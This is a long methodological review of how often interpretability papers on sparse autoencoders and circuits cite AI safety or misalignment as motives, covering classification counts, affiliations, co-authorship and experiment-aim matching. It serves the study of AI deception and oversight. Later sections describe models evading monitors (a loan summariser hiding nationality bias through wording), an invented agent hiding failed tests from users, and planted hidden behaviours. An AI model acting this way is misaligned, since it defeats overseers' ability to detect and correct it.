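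The 12% figure is almost certainly too low an estimate of the share of studies that give safety as a reason. Cunningham and colleagues open their paper with the risk of deceptive AI, but their contribution is a way of finding features, so a rule like this one would put the paper in one of the top two rows. The opposite mistake should be rare, since people who write a whole paper about safety nearly always say that safety matters.

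Some of the 17 safety studies may have only a general safety motive and not mention misalignment. Lamsiyah and colleagues also label each study by its use, and the label closest to safety is "behavioral regulation", which covers refusal, bias, unlearning, adversarial behaviour and safety control. Someone can study why a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb without raising the possibility that the chatbot might deceive its developers.

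Counting only one topic per study undercounts topics that are usually secondary. Lamsiyah and colleagues found eight studies with linguistic structure as their primary topic, and 15 when they included studies with a secondary linguistic purpose. They rightly warn that their counts do not establish how common each kind of research is in the field. They assembled the 138 studies for a critical review and did not draw them at random.

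### A classification of 55,794 conference papers

A much larger count covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. In this 2026 project, a language model called DeepSeek V4 Flash read the title and abstract of 55,794 papers and put each one into one of four classes:

- AI safety, in the sense of frontier AI and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
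- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and scored how centrally the paper addresses safety on a seven-point scale. A further pass through the full texts traced the organisations and funders behind the safety papers.

The share of accepted papers classed as safety rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. Papers from 2026 make up 43% of the safety class even though that year's NeurIPS is missing, so the totals for all years mostly describe recent work.

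Interpretability is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety class. Scheming and deception has 34 papers, or 1.5%. Each paper has only one subdomain, so the 17 counts add up to exactly 2,328, and the 34 may not include every paper at the three leading conferences that deals with deceptive AI. For example, a paper that trains a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active when a model lies fits under both interpretability and scheming and deception. If the classifier labels it interpretability, it isn't counted among the 34, even if the abstract mentions lying prominently. Scalable oversight (164 papers), monitoring (53) and control (9) may be undercounted in the same way, because they are reasons for doing interpretability research as well as subjects of their own.

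The classifier also couldn't see reasons that authors give only after the abstract, as Cunningham and colleagues do with deception.

The 657 interpretability papers are all papers that the classifier took to be safety papers, because only papers in the safety class get a subdomain. An interpretability paper whose abstract doesn't mention safety can end up in the explainability class instead. The 657 therefore can't be used to measure what share of interpretability papers belongs to AI safety, since that share would be 100% whatever the papers contain. The project's authors acknowledge that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

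### Which fraction the public data could give

The project's authors have published their prompts, spreadsheets and code, so a count for sparse autoencoder and circuit papers is possible. The searchable table on their website is not enough by itself, because it lists only the 2,328 safety papers. A count needs the sparse autoencoder and circuit papers from all four classes, which means searching the full list of accepted papers with a definition that mentions only methods. The first fraction to compute is

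share labelled safety = (SAE and circuit papers in the safety class) / (SAE and circuit papers in all four classes)

This measures what a language model thought of the abstracts. For the authors' own reasons, the denominator stays the same but the numerator changes:

share with a misalignment motive = (SAE and circuit papers that state a misalignment motive) / (SAE and circuit papers in all four classes)

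No spreadsheet of titles and abstracts can supply that numerator in full, since somebody, or some model, has to read the introductions.

Different ways of counting can give very different answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the website classes 120 of 200 sparse autoencoder and circuit papers as safety, 50 as explainability and 30 as general capabilities. A misalignment motive appears in 30 of the safety papers, 5 of the explainability papers and 1 of the general capabilities papers. Then 60% of all the papers are labelled safety, but 18% (36 of 200) have a misalignment motive. Looking only at the safety papers would give 25% (30 of 120) and miss the six other papers that have the motive.

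The full set of papers is probably small enough to study without sampling. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) puts mechanistic interpretability at 100 papers across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth, and suggests that it could reach 300 to 500 a year by 2027. Two coders could read every introduction from a year with 100 papers. The paper attributes the growth to the use of large models in medicine, law and national security, where understanding an output becomes "a safety and regulatory requirement". That may be why the topic is growing, but researchers can respond to this demand and still give quite different reasons in their papers.

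### What explainability papers claim

In *Position*, an ICML paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability researchers should prioritize foundations, such as clear definitions and goals, over new ad-hoc methods, though they do not call for a pause on developing methods. To support this, they surveyed papers from six conferences, starting with NeurIPS and ICML 2023 and ending with ICLR 2025. They searched the abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable", then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which papers mainly claimed to study explainability. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers that remained.

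Moshkovitz and colleagues asked Gemini what a paper claims and deliberately did not ask whether the claims were true. The same procedure would suit a count of motives, since a stated motivation is also a claim. But their 20 questions cover methods, definitions, applications, user studies and tests, and none is about safety, alignment or any other reason for doing the work.

Two of the questions identify the relevant papers by asking whether a paper is mainly about mechanistic interpretability and whether it is mainly about concept-based explanations, a group that includes sparse autoencoders. The published results don't include the paper counts in this table, but they can be calculated from the published fractions.

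| Conference | Explainability papers (implied) | Mechanistic interpretability | Concept-based, including SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 38 | 8% | 34% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 114 | 18% | 32% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 20% | 28% |
| ICML 2024 | 81 | 17% | 26% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 126 | 23% | 33% |
| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 30% | 34% |
| Average of the six | | 19% | 31% |

The 19% average for mechanistic interpretability gives the 38 papers from ICML 2023 as much weight as the 163 from ICLR 2025. Weighting by the number of papers raises it to about 22%, or roughly 133 papers, and leaves the concept-based figure at 31%. Mechanistic interpretability's share rose from one edition to the next at all three conferences, so 30% is probably a better estimate of its share of recent explainability research than 19%.

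The concept-based share was already 34% at ICML 2023, before Cunningham and colleagues or Anthropic had released their sparse autoencoder papers. Much of that category must therefore be older work, such as using the concept "striped" to explain why an image classifier answered "zebra". The two categories also overlap, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many sparse autoencoder papers describe their work as mechanistic interpretability. Adding 19% and 31% therefore doesn't show that half of explainability papers concern sparse autoencoders or circuits.

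Mechanistic interpretability's share of explainability papers also varies by venue. In a smaller check of 2025 papers, it was 27% at ACL, a language conference, and 8% at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

Gemini also classified 76% of the papers as claiming to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact through experiments, and 56% as claiming to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model. Neither percentage is evidence about safety. The impact question gives debugging a model, improving its performance and finding spurious correlations as examples, so a paper that uses explanations to improve a bird classifier counts toward the 76%. Both percentages cover all explainability papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not report them separately for mechanistic interpretability, so they could be higher or lower for circuits.

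To check Gemini's answers, Moshkovitz and colleagues picked 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%), but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. There were 20 questions, so each got about one check on average, which is too few to verify any single percentage in the table.

They also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explainability methods, which comes closer to counting reasons. Understanding patterns in data and increasing trust each came up in 59% of the projects, debugging and model improvement in 53%, and compliance with regulations in 9%. The published results do not list safety as a goal. But only 4 of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, so the answers mainly describe people who use older methods to show which inputs influenced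 a prediction.

### Safety subdomains at ten conferences

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) ask how AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and they also provide a second large count of safety papers. They use the abstracts of 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including language and ethics conferences that the 55,794-paper classification leaves out. Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled the papers in two stages and classified 2,182 as safety papers.

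| Subdomain | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2.3%) | 18 (0.8%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

In both counts, interpretability is by far the largest subdomain, and very few papers have deception as their main subject. But the counts share many papers and were made with related models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. Silva and Oduro's figures also put each paper under only one primary subdomain, so the count of 14 has the same limitation as the count of 34.

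In the second stage of Silva and Oduro's procedure, the model scored how central the safety concern was to each paper, with 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal as important as the others and 3 for the primary goal. Papers that scored 1 were removed, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. A sentence in an abstract saying that the method may one day help with alignment is the kind of mention that would score 1. The confirmed total therefore leaves out many passing mentions, and a count of all papers that mention safety would have to include the 990 rejected ones. This score was the least reliable label in the study, with a kappa of 0.46 between DeepSeek and a second model.

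Silva and Oduro's definition of safety causes a bigger problem for interpretability. Their written rules put an interpretability paper in the safety class if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, "even on toy models". A paper on how a tiny network learns to add numbers can qualify even if its authors only want to understand arithmetic in neural networks. This rule makes sense for a map of research that could be useful for safety, but it means the 761 papers include an unknown number with no stated safety motive.

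Silva and Oduro found that 37% of the 2,182 safety papers, or about 800, describe no harm in the abstract, in either safety or ethics vocabulary. The whole interpretability subdomain has fewer papers than that, so the share of interpretability papers that name no harm could be anything from none to all, based on the totals alone. Silva and Oduro recorded the vocabulary for each paper separately and plan to release the labels. Cross-tabulating these labels with the subdomains would show how many interpretability abstracts describe a harm in safety terms. That would be the closest anyone has come to counting safety framing in this field, though it would still leave out the introductions.

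They also report that only 2% of the interpretability papers mention harm to people or social groups. The instructions excluded catastrophic risk from that question, so the figure doesn't measure how many papers have a safety motive. It does suggest that few of the abstracts mention discrimination or other present-day harm.

The rules also split explainability between classes. Explanations for people affected by a decision count as ethics, and explanations of narrow models count as reliability. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who had put 344 of the same papers in a single explainability category. Silva and Oduro's first stage assigned 153 of them to reliability and explainability, 66 to safety, 63 to ethics and 62 to general machine learning. A search limited to the safety class would have missed four out of five of these papers.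 The loss is probably smaller for sparse autoencoders and circuits, since work on the internals of language models often fits the rule about general insight, but nobody has measured it.

### The range these counts allow

For sparse autoencoders, the counts support only a rough minimum for safety framing. If all 17 safety studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey state a safety reason, at least 12% of the 138 studies do. The other 121 could also mention safety in their introductions without changing any published figure, so the share could be anywhere from 12% to 100%. The minimum for misalignment is lower, because some of the 17 may be about refusal or bias and never mention deception or loss of control. Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows that this minimum is above zero, but these sources contain no figure for it.

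The two ends of the range are not equally likely. Methods papers often open with a reason much broader than their contribution, and 44% of the studies in the survey are about dictionary design or methods for studying features, so the share that mentions safety somewhere is probably well above 12%. Considerably fewer probably give misalignment as their main reason, but that is a judgement about how people write introductions, and a few hours of reading could overturn it.

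The existing counts don't establish even a minimum for how often circuit papers name safety. The survey includes the 20 studies under "circuits and reasoning" because they concern sparse autoencoders, and none of the larger counts separates circuit papers from the rest of interpretability. These sources are therefore consistent with both the claim that fear of deceptive AI motivates most circuit research and the claim that it motivates hardly any.

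## Who writes the papers: groups tied to AI safety and others

University students, company researchers and newcomers on short AI safety fellowships all write papers on sparse autoencoders and circuits, and some people belong to two of these groups. Whether a paper counts as safety-affiliated can therefore depend on how a researcher defines a tie to AI safety. The researcher has to settle that definition before asking whether safety framing comes mainly from authors with such ties.

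### Four rules for affiliation

A paper could count as safety-affiliated because of any of these:

- Lead author's employer: the first or last author works for an AI safety organisation. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it.
- Any author's employer: at least one author works for such an organisation.
- Programme or mentor: an AI safety training programme hosted the project or provided its supervisor.
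- Funder: the authors thank an AI safety funder for supporting the work.

Bibliometric studies often link a paper to an organisation if at least one author works there. The *AI safety* page of ETO, a research data project at Georgetown University, lists each organisation's articles this way. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of technology companies in language research, compares citations for papers with at least one industry author and papers with at least one university author. This rule is easy to apply, but it can link a paper to an organisation through one co-author in twelve, and it puts a paper with both university and company authors in both groups.

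Neither employer rule works well for fellowships. In *What holds AI safety together*, a group of social science PhD students mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers and found universities at the centre. A reader suggested that fellowships might explain part of this, since their mentors come from other institutions. The students agreed and added that fellows might list their graduate programme as their affiliation.

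The affiliations listed on a paper can also omit an author's employer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) lists MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program alongside universities such as EPFL and Harvard. Its last author is Neel Nanda, whose affiliation Sharkey and colleagues give as Google DeepMind, but the paper does not list Google DeepMind.

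Every rule also requires a list of safety organisations, and it is hard to decide whether the large AI companies belong on it. Google DeepMind, for example, employs safety researchers and many people who work on other things, but an author line usually gives only the company's name.

### One paper coded four ways

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a fault in sparse autoencoders. One of their examples is a feature that activates on words starting with "S" but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates in its place. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

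"A is for Absorption" has six authors. David Chanin, the first, lists LASR Labs and University College London, and shares equal credit with the next three, who list only LASR Labs. Satvik Golechha is independent. Joseph Bloom, the last author, lists LASR Labs and Decode Research. The one-sentence acknowledgements credit the LASR Labs research programme and name no funder.

LASR (London AI Safety Research) is hard to call an employer. In a 2024 call for applications, Robertson described a 13-week, full-time programme that pays £11,000 and has small teams write a paper under an experienced researcher. If LASR counts only as a programme, the result under both employer rules depends on how Decode Research is classified. Decode builds and runs Neuronpedia, a project that aims to speed up interpretability research, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). On its fundraising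 page, Decode argues that there is no benefit in assuming that advanced AI will be naturally aligned. A coder could classify Decode as a safety organisation because of that argument, or as a maker of research tools because of its work.

| Rule | Evidence | Safety-affiliated? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author's employer | University College London; Decode Research | Only if Decode counts |
| Any author's employer | The same two | Only if Decode counts |
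| Programme or mentor | LASR Labs | Yes |
| Funder | None named | No |

The "no" in the last row is based only on the paper's text and does not account for the programme's own funding. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, lists a recommended grant of £230,010 to LASR Labs on its *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* page. A coder who also counted the programme's funders could change the answer to yes. But that would make the funder rule much like the programme rule, because many of these programmes have outside funding.

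ML Anthology's *Chanin, David* page lists a 2024 workshop version of the paper without Golechha, the only author with no LASR affiliation. A stricter rule requiring every author to have a tie to AI safety could have classified the two versions differently.

Affiliation also doesn't reliably show how much a paper discusses safety. LASR says in *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open* that it focuses on reducing existential risk from advanced AI. Chanin and colleagues' introduction mentions deception in only one sentence, which lists "bias or deceptive behavior" as things a feature might need to track reliably.

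### The organisations behind safety papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which classified 55,794 conference papers, has the largest count of affiliations. The team listed safety organisations, programmes and funders, then searched for those names on the first page and in the acknowledgements of each paper classified as safety research. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

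The model also picked a primary organisation for each paper, the one that seemed to have led the work. A company could be primary only if its own authors led the paper, but a fellowship programme could be primary even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements.

About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text (26%) had a verified link to an organisation on the list. The share fell from 56% (5 of 9) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026, though nine papers are too few to say much about 2019. Excluding both years leaves about 445 linked papers out of 1,320 for 2020 to 2025, or roughly a third, so the 2026 share was about half the average for those six years. The team concludes that most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety groups. That is probably right, but a fixed list can miss newer organisations, which would exaggerate the fall.

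The ranking of organisations depends on whether papers are counted by primary organisation or by any affiliation. By primary organisation, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. By any affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Mila's primary count is slightly inflated because the team let the model use a looser standard for non-corporate organisations than for companies, so the count includes some papers that Mila members only co-wrote or mentored.

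ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a broader definition of safety research and counts a paper for every institution with an author on it. It ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford highest. Claims that MATS produces the most safety papers and that Google does could therefore both match their sources.

Authors credit Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, far more than any other funder. They credit the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

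These figures are lower bounds on ties to the listed organisations. The search covered only each paper's first page and the start of its acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The team estimates that the search missed around 10% of affiliations. If it missed the same fraction of linked papers, the true total would be about 670, or 29%. Other counts by organisation have also had trouble with missing papers. After *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* came out, a reader pointed to missing mechanistic interpretability papers from Google DeepMind, and a co-author asked for links to find out what had gone wrong.

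The figures could overstate ties to safety work because the list includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A co-author from either company can link a paper to the "safety ecosystem" without ever having worked on safety.

The published totals also cover every kind of safety paper, including work on jailbreaks and alignment training. They do not show how many interpretability papers, or how many on sparse autoencoders or circuits, have a link, though anyone could work this out from the project's spreadsheets.

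### Whether affiliated authors name safety more often

Even that calculation could not show whether affiliated authors give safety reasons more often than others do, because the project looked for organisations only in the papers in its safety class. A circuit paper whose abstract doesn't hint at safety is probably missing from that class, whether it was written by a MATS fellow or by someone with no ties to AI safety groups.

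The comparison needs to include every sparse autoencoder and circuit paper in the chosen venues, whatever motivation it states. It could look like this table, which uses invented numbers.

| | Misalignment motive | No misalignment motive | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-affiliated | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Other | 64 | 256 | 320 |
| Total | 112 | 288 | 400 |

Misalignment is a stated motive in 60% of the affiliated papers and 20% of the others. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if the papers are a random sample. Most of the papers with this motive (64 of 112, or 57%) are still unaffiliated, because there are many more unaffiliated papers overall.

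Now suppose a classifier keeps only the papers whose abstracts sound like safety research. It keeps 50 affiliated papers, 42 with the motive, and 70 others, 56 with the motive. The shares are now 84% and 80%, so a large difference between the groups has almost vanished. This happened because the classifier removed most of the papers without the motive, which had accounted for the difference.

Collecting papers through safety organisations causes a related problem. One of the people behind the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, said their best ways of finding papers were asking safety organisations what they had produced and following references in review articles. These methods are sensible for a reading list, but in this comparison they would bring in the affiliated groups' ordinary papers as well as their best-known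 ones, while including only those papers from other groups that somebody had already noticed.

Missed affiliations shrink the measured gap between the groups only modestly. If the rule missed half of the 80 affiliated papers in the invented table, and these were typical of the group, the other group would grow to 360 papers, 88 of them with the motive. Its share would rise from 20% to 24%, and the gap would shrink from 40 percentage points to about 36.

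A bigger danger is that coders who see "MATS" on the first page will expect a safety motive and read one into the paper. Names, affiliations and acknowledgements should be removed before the motives are coded, and a different person should code the affiliations. Comparing papers from the same year also helps, because the share of papers from affiliated groups has been changing. Even then, a gap between affiliated and other papers would not show that programmes such as MATS teach people to write about misalignment, since people who already worry about it are more likely to apply.

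### Who writes with whom

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a cultural divide in interpretability research. Co-authorship is one way to test how far that divide affects who works together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is a useful model, though it covers a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

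They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and scored each author by combining that author's papers. Leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set left 4,564 authors, and they linked every pair who had written together.

Of the co-authorship links among these safety and ethics authors, 83.1% joined two people on the same side. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because links between the two sides are included in both groups' totals. Per 1,000 links, the percentages imply about 469 between safety authors, 362 between ethics authors and 169 between the two sides. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, nearly half of the links would have been between the two sides.

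Some of this separation comes from the method. Authors get their scores from their papers, so people who write together tend to end up on the same side because they share papers. About half of the 4,564 authors had both safety and ethics keywords in their work. The calculation must have assigned at least some of them to a side, because an author with only safety keywords and one with only ethics keywords cannot have a paper in common.

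The distances between authors suggest a milder divide. Roytburg and Miller counted the co-authorship steps separating pairs of authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But the figure for ethics–ethics pairs was only 15.0%, so by this measure ethics authors were slightly further from each other than from safety authors. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

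Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics research. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would matter however one divided this network.

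Their labels would not work for sparse autoencoder and circuit papers. The safety list includes both "interpretability" and "mechanistic interpretability", so nearly everyone would start out labelled as a safety author. A study of this field would have to label people by their ties to safety organisations, and find those ties in their earlier work or CVs rather than in the papers that link them.

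In Chanin and colleagues' paper, the number of links between groups depends on how its six authors, who form 15 pairs, are classified. If the LASR acknowledgement makes all six safety-affiliated, all 15 links fall within one group. If it does not, and Golechha has no other tie to safety but the remaining five do, 5 of the 15 links cross between groups.

The students who mapped the 200 safety papers weighted each link between coauthors by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors, to keep long author lists from dominating. A link from a two-author paper counts as 1, and one from a six-author paper as about 0.45. The students also found that people whose affiliations varied between papers made up less than 10% of the authors, but over 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest paths between others. Labeling these people "affiliated" or "other" would hide many of the connections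 a study like this is meant to find, so they need their own label.

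## Comparing the stated aim with what is tested

A paper's experiments may have little to do with the reason it gives for why the work matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that "the evaluation should match the claimed contribution". They wrote that the best test of a tool meant to help doctors diagnose patients is to have doctors diagnose patients with it. If that is too hard to arrange, researchers can run a simpler experiment with ordinary people, or measure a proxy such as sparsity without involving people. They thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the kind of model in question was interpretable, and possibly also when a method was immature or human experiments would be unethical.

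### The match grade

The match grade, created for this reference, applies the same idea to stated motivations. A coder takes one reason given in a paper and scores how directly the paper's experiments test it, from 0 to 3. The examples in the table are invented, and all of them have the same stated aim of detecting deception by AI systems.

| Grade | What the experiments test | Invented example |
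|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that bears on the stated motivation | The authors halve the time it takes to train a sparse autoencoder. |
| 1 | Proxy metrics or a toy task only | Their autoencoder copies a model's activations more accurately with fewer active features. |
| 2 | A simplified version of the stated problem | They tell a chatbot to lie about a used car's accident record, then look for a feature that separates its lies from its honest answers. |
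| 3 | The stated problem itself, against a baseline that uses no interpretability | They collect cases in which a coding agent hid failed tests from its user without anyone telling it to. They then compare how many of these the features catch with how many a second language model catches by reading the agent's messages and actions. |

The grade describes what the authors tested, whatever they found. The last example would get a 3 even if the features missed every case.

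A paper that gives several reasons gets a separate grade for each. For example, a paper might mention both deception and debugging, then use its features to fix a translation fault and show that this works better than retraining the model. It would get a 3 for debugging and a 0 for deception, and averaging the two would hide both results. Papers that give no reason beyond improving a method get no grade, because they make no wider claim to test.

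An experiment on the stated problem gets a 2 if it has no baseline, because it can't show whether interpretability was needed. An experiment on a simplified problem also gets a 2, even with an excellent baseline. Since the same score can reflect either weakness, it makes sense to record the baseline in a separate column. When the motive is scientific understanding, the baseline is what a researcher could have learned about the model from its inputs and outputs alone.

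Coders should write down what a direct test would look like before they read the experiments, because almost any result can seem relevant to deception in hindsight. If two people grade the same papers, a weighted kappa suits the scale better than an unweighted one, since it penalises a disagreement between 0 and 3 more than one between 1 and 2. Reporting how many papers got each grade is also better than reporting a mean, which treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3.

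### How hard a 3 is to reach for deception

The used-car example gets only a 2 because the model lied on instruction. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why that matters in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They contrast this with animal deception, such as a stick insect fooling predators by its shape or an opossum playing dead by instinct. A bluffing poker player, however, acts because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would play differently against someone likely to react differently. A detector of strategic deception has to work on cases like the bluff.

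Many experiments on language models may study false statements made without any plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that other researchers trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has probably learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything in particular. A model that plays a deceptive character may only be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so a statement that researchers label as a lie may be sincere. A feature that detects any of these cases could still fail to detect deception by a model that plans to deceive.

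Realistic settings don't necessarily solve the problem. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second model that made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have deliberately concealed its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Someone building a deception detector needs to know which to decide whether the detector should go off.

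Smith and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that researchers lacked the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception properly. One way around this is to look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in comparing detectors that use a model's internal activity with monitors that use only text.

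Researchers trying to debug a model can usually find a real bug to test their method on, while those trying to detect deceptive AI may have no agreed example. If papers motivated by misalignment got lower grades than papers motivated by debugging, part of the difference could come from the problem being harder to test rather than from weaker research.

### Why the baseline matters

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, an ICML position paper, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticize comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". For instance, someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to make a model refuse harmful requests should check whether a well-chosen prompt or a little fine-tuning works better. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

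Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison for explanations in *Would this change your answer?* One case is a coding mistake by Google's Gemma 3 27B. Given a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), the model answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names apparently caused the mistake.

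The researchers collected many such cases. They then gave another language model the original transcript and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, the model could also consult a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Each time, the model chose up to 32 positions in the text and received descriptions of the 15 most active features at each one. It predicted no better with the autoencoder than with the transcript alone, and two other tools for reading activations did not help either. Without the transcript-only runs, every correct prediction made with the autoencoder would have looked like evidence that the tool helped.

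The strength of the baseline also matters. *AuditBench* (2026) trained hidden behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion into models, then measured how often an automated investigator could identify them. In one group of models, tools that read the model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% with its default tools to 46.9%. Even where the internal tools helped most, the best tools that worked from outside the model did better. An experiment like this would get a 2 for a deception motive however strong its baseline, because the researchers planted the behaviours.

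Some comparisons lack a baseline that doesn't use the model's internals. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features with ordinary activations for detecting lies, using one layer of a Gemma model. On most datasets, the features scored about the same as the activations or slightly worse. This helps anyone deciding whether to train an autoencoder. But ordinary activations are also part of the model's internals, so the comparison doesn't show whether detecting the lies required looking inside the model at all.

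### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues judge the usefulness of interpretability research on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper describes an action that someone could take because of its findings. It ranges from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something outside interpretability research.

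They rate Wang and colleagues' paper on the Mary-and-John circuit low on both concreteness and testing. They see it as groundwork for others, and they call such exploratory work imperative for the field. Some methods for checking scientific models before anyone trusts their predictions are concrete but untested. One of their examples that rates high on both is a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to human players.

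Validation resembles the match grade, but it concerns whatever action the authors propose, even if that action is unrelated to their stated motivation. Authors might open with deceptive AI and then show, in careful trials, that their features remove factual errors from a model better than fine-tuning does. Their paper would score high on both dimensions and still get a 0 for deception. Authors who only want to know how a model adds numbers could get a 3 for scientific understanding without proposing any action, if they use the model's circuit to predict mistakes that nobody could have foreseen from its earlier answers.

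The match grade does not measure concreteness. Concreteness is closer to Birhane and colleagues' scale for how well a paper justifies a societal need, since more specific papers score higher on both.

Orgad and colleagues also report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to the ICML 2025 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. The other papers did not necessarily show practical value, and the share may differ elsewhere. The organisers had asked for practical applications, comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, and ways to measure real-world impact, so people with purely exploratory work had less reason to submit.

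The 21.8% also depends on how many reviewers read each paper. If three reviewers read each paper and flagged papers independently, each would have had to flag only about 8% to produce that figure. The figure also describes interpretability research in general. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability accepted 82 posters, of which 8 have sparse autoencoders in the title, while others are about recommender systems, X-rays and patient monitoring.

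### Claims that go further than the method

Authors can also claim more than their methods can establish. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, another ICML position paper, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers from 2021 to 2026. They placed each claim and its method on a three-rung scale based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

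| Rung | What the method does | Wording that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Finds that a feature or other internal activity goes along with something | "correlates with", "predicts" |
| 2. Intervention | Changes part of the model and measures the effect | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Establishes what would have happened in a particular case, or that no other mechanism could be responsible | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

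The score for each claim is

gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method)

Suppose researchers train a probe to tell singular nouns from plural ones and write that the model "encodes" number. The probe is on rung 1 and the wording is on rung 3, so the gap is 2. If they swap the activity of some attention heads, see the output change and claim to have found "the circuit", the gap is 1. The swap shows that those heads affect the output, but another set of heads might do the same job.

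Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because the rate was similar for claims in abstracts (53.3%) and claims elsewhere (52.9%).

The average share of claims with a gap was 0.64 in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 0.35 in the 7 applied papers. Joshi and colleagues suggest that applied authors tend to write about how well a system performs, so they have less reason to use words like "encodes". That is plausible, though seven papers is a very small group. The paper gives no separate figure for sparse autoencoders.

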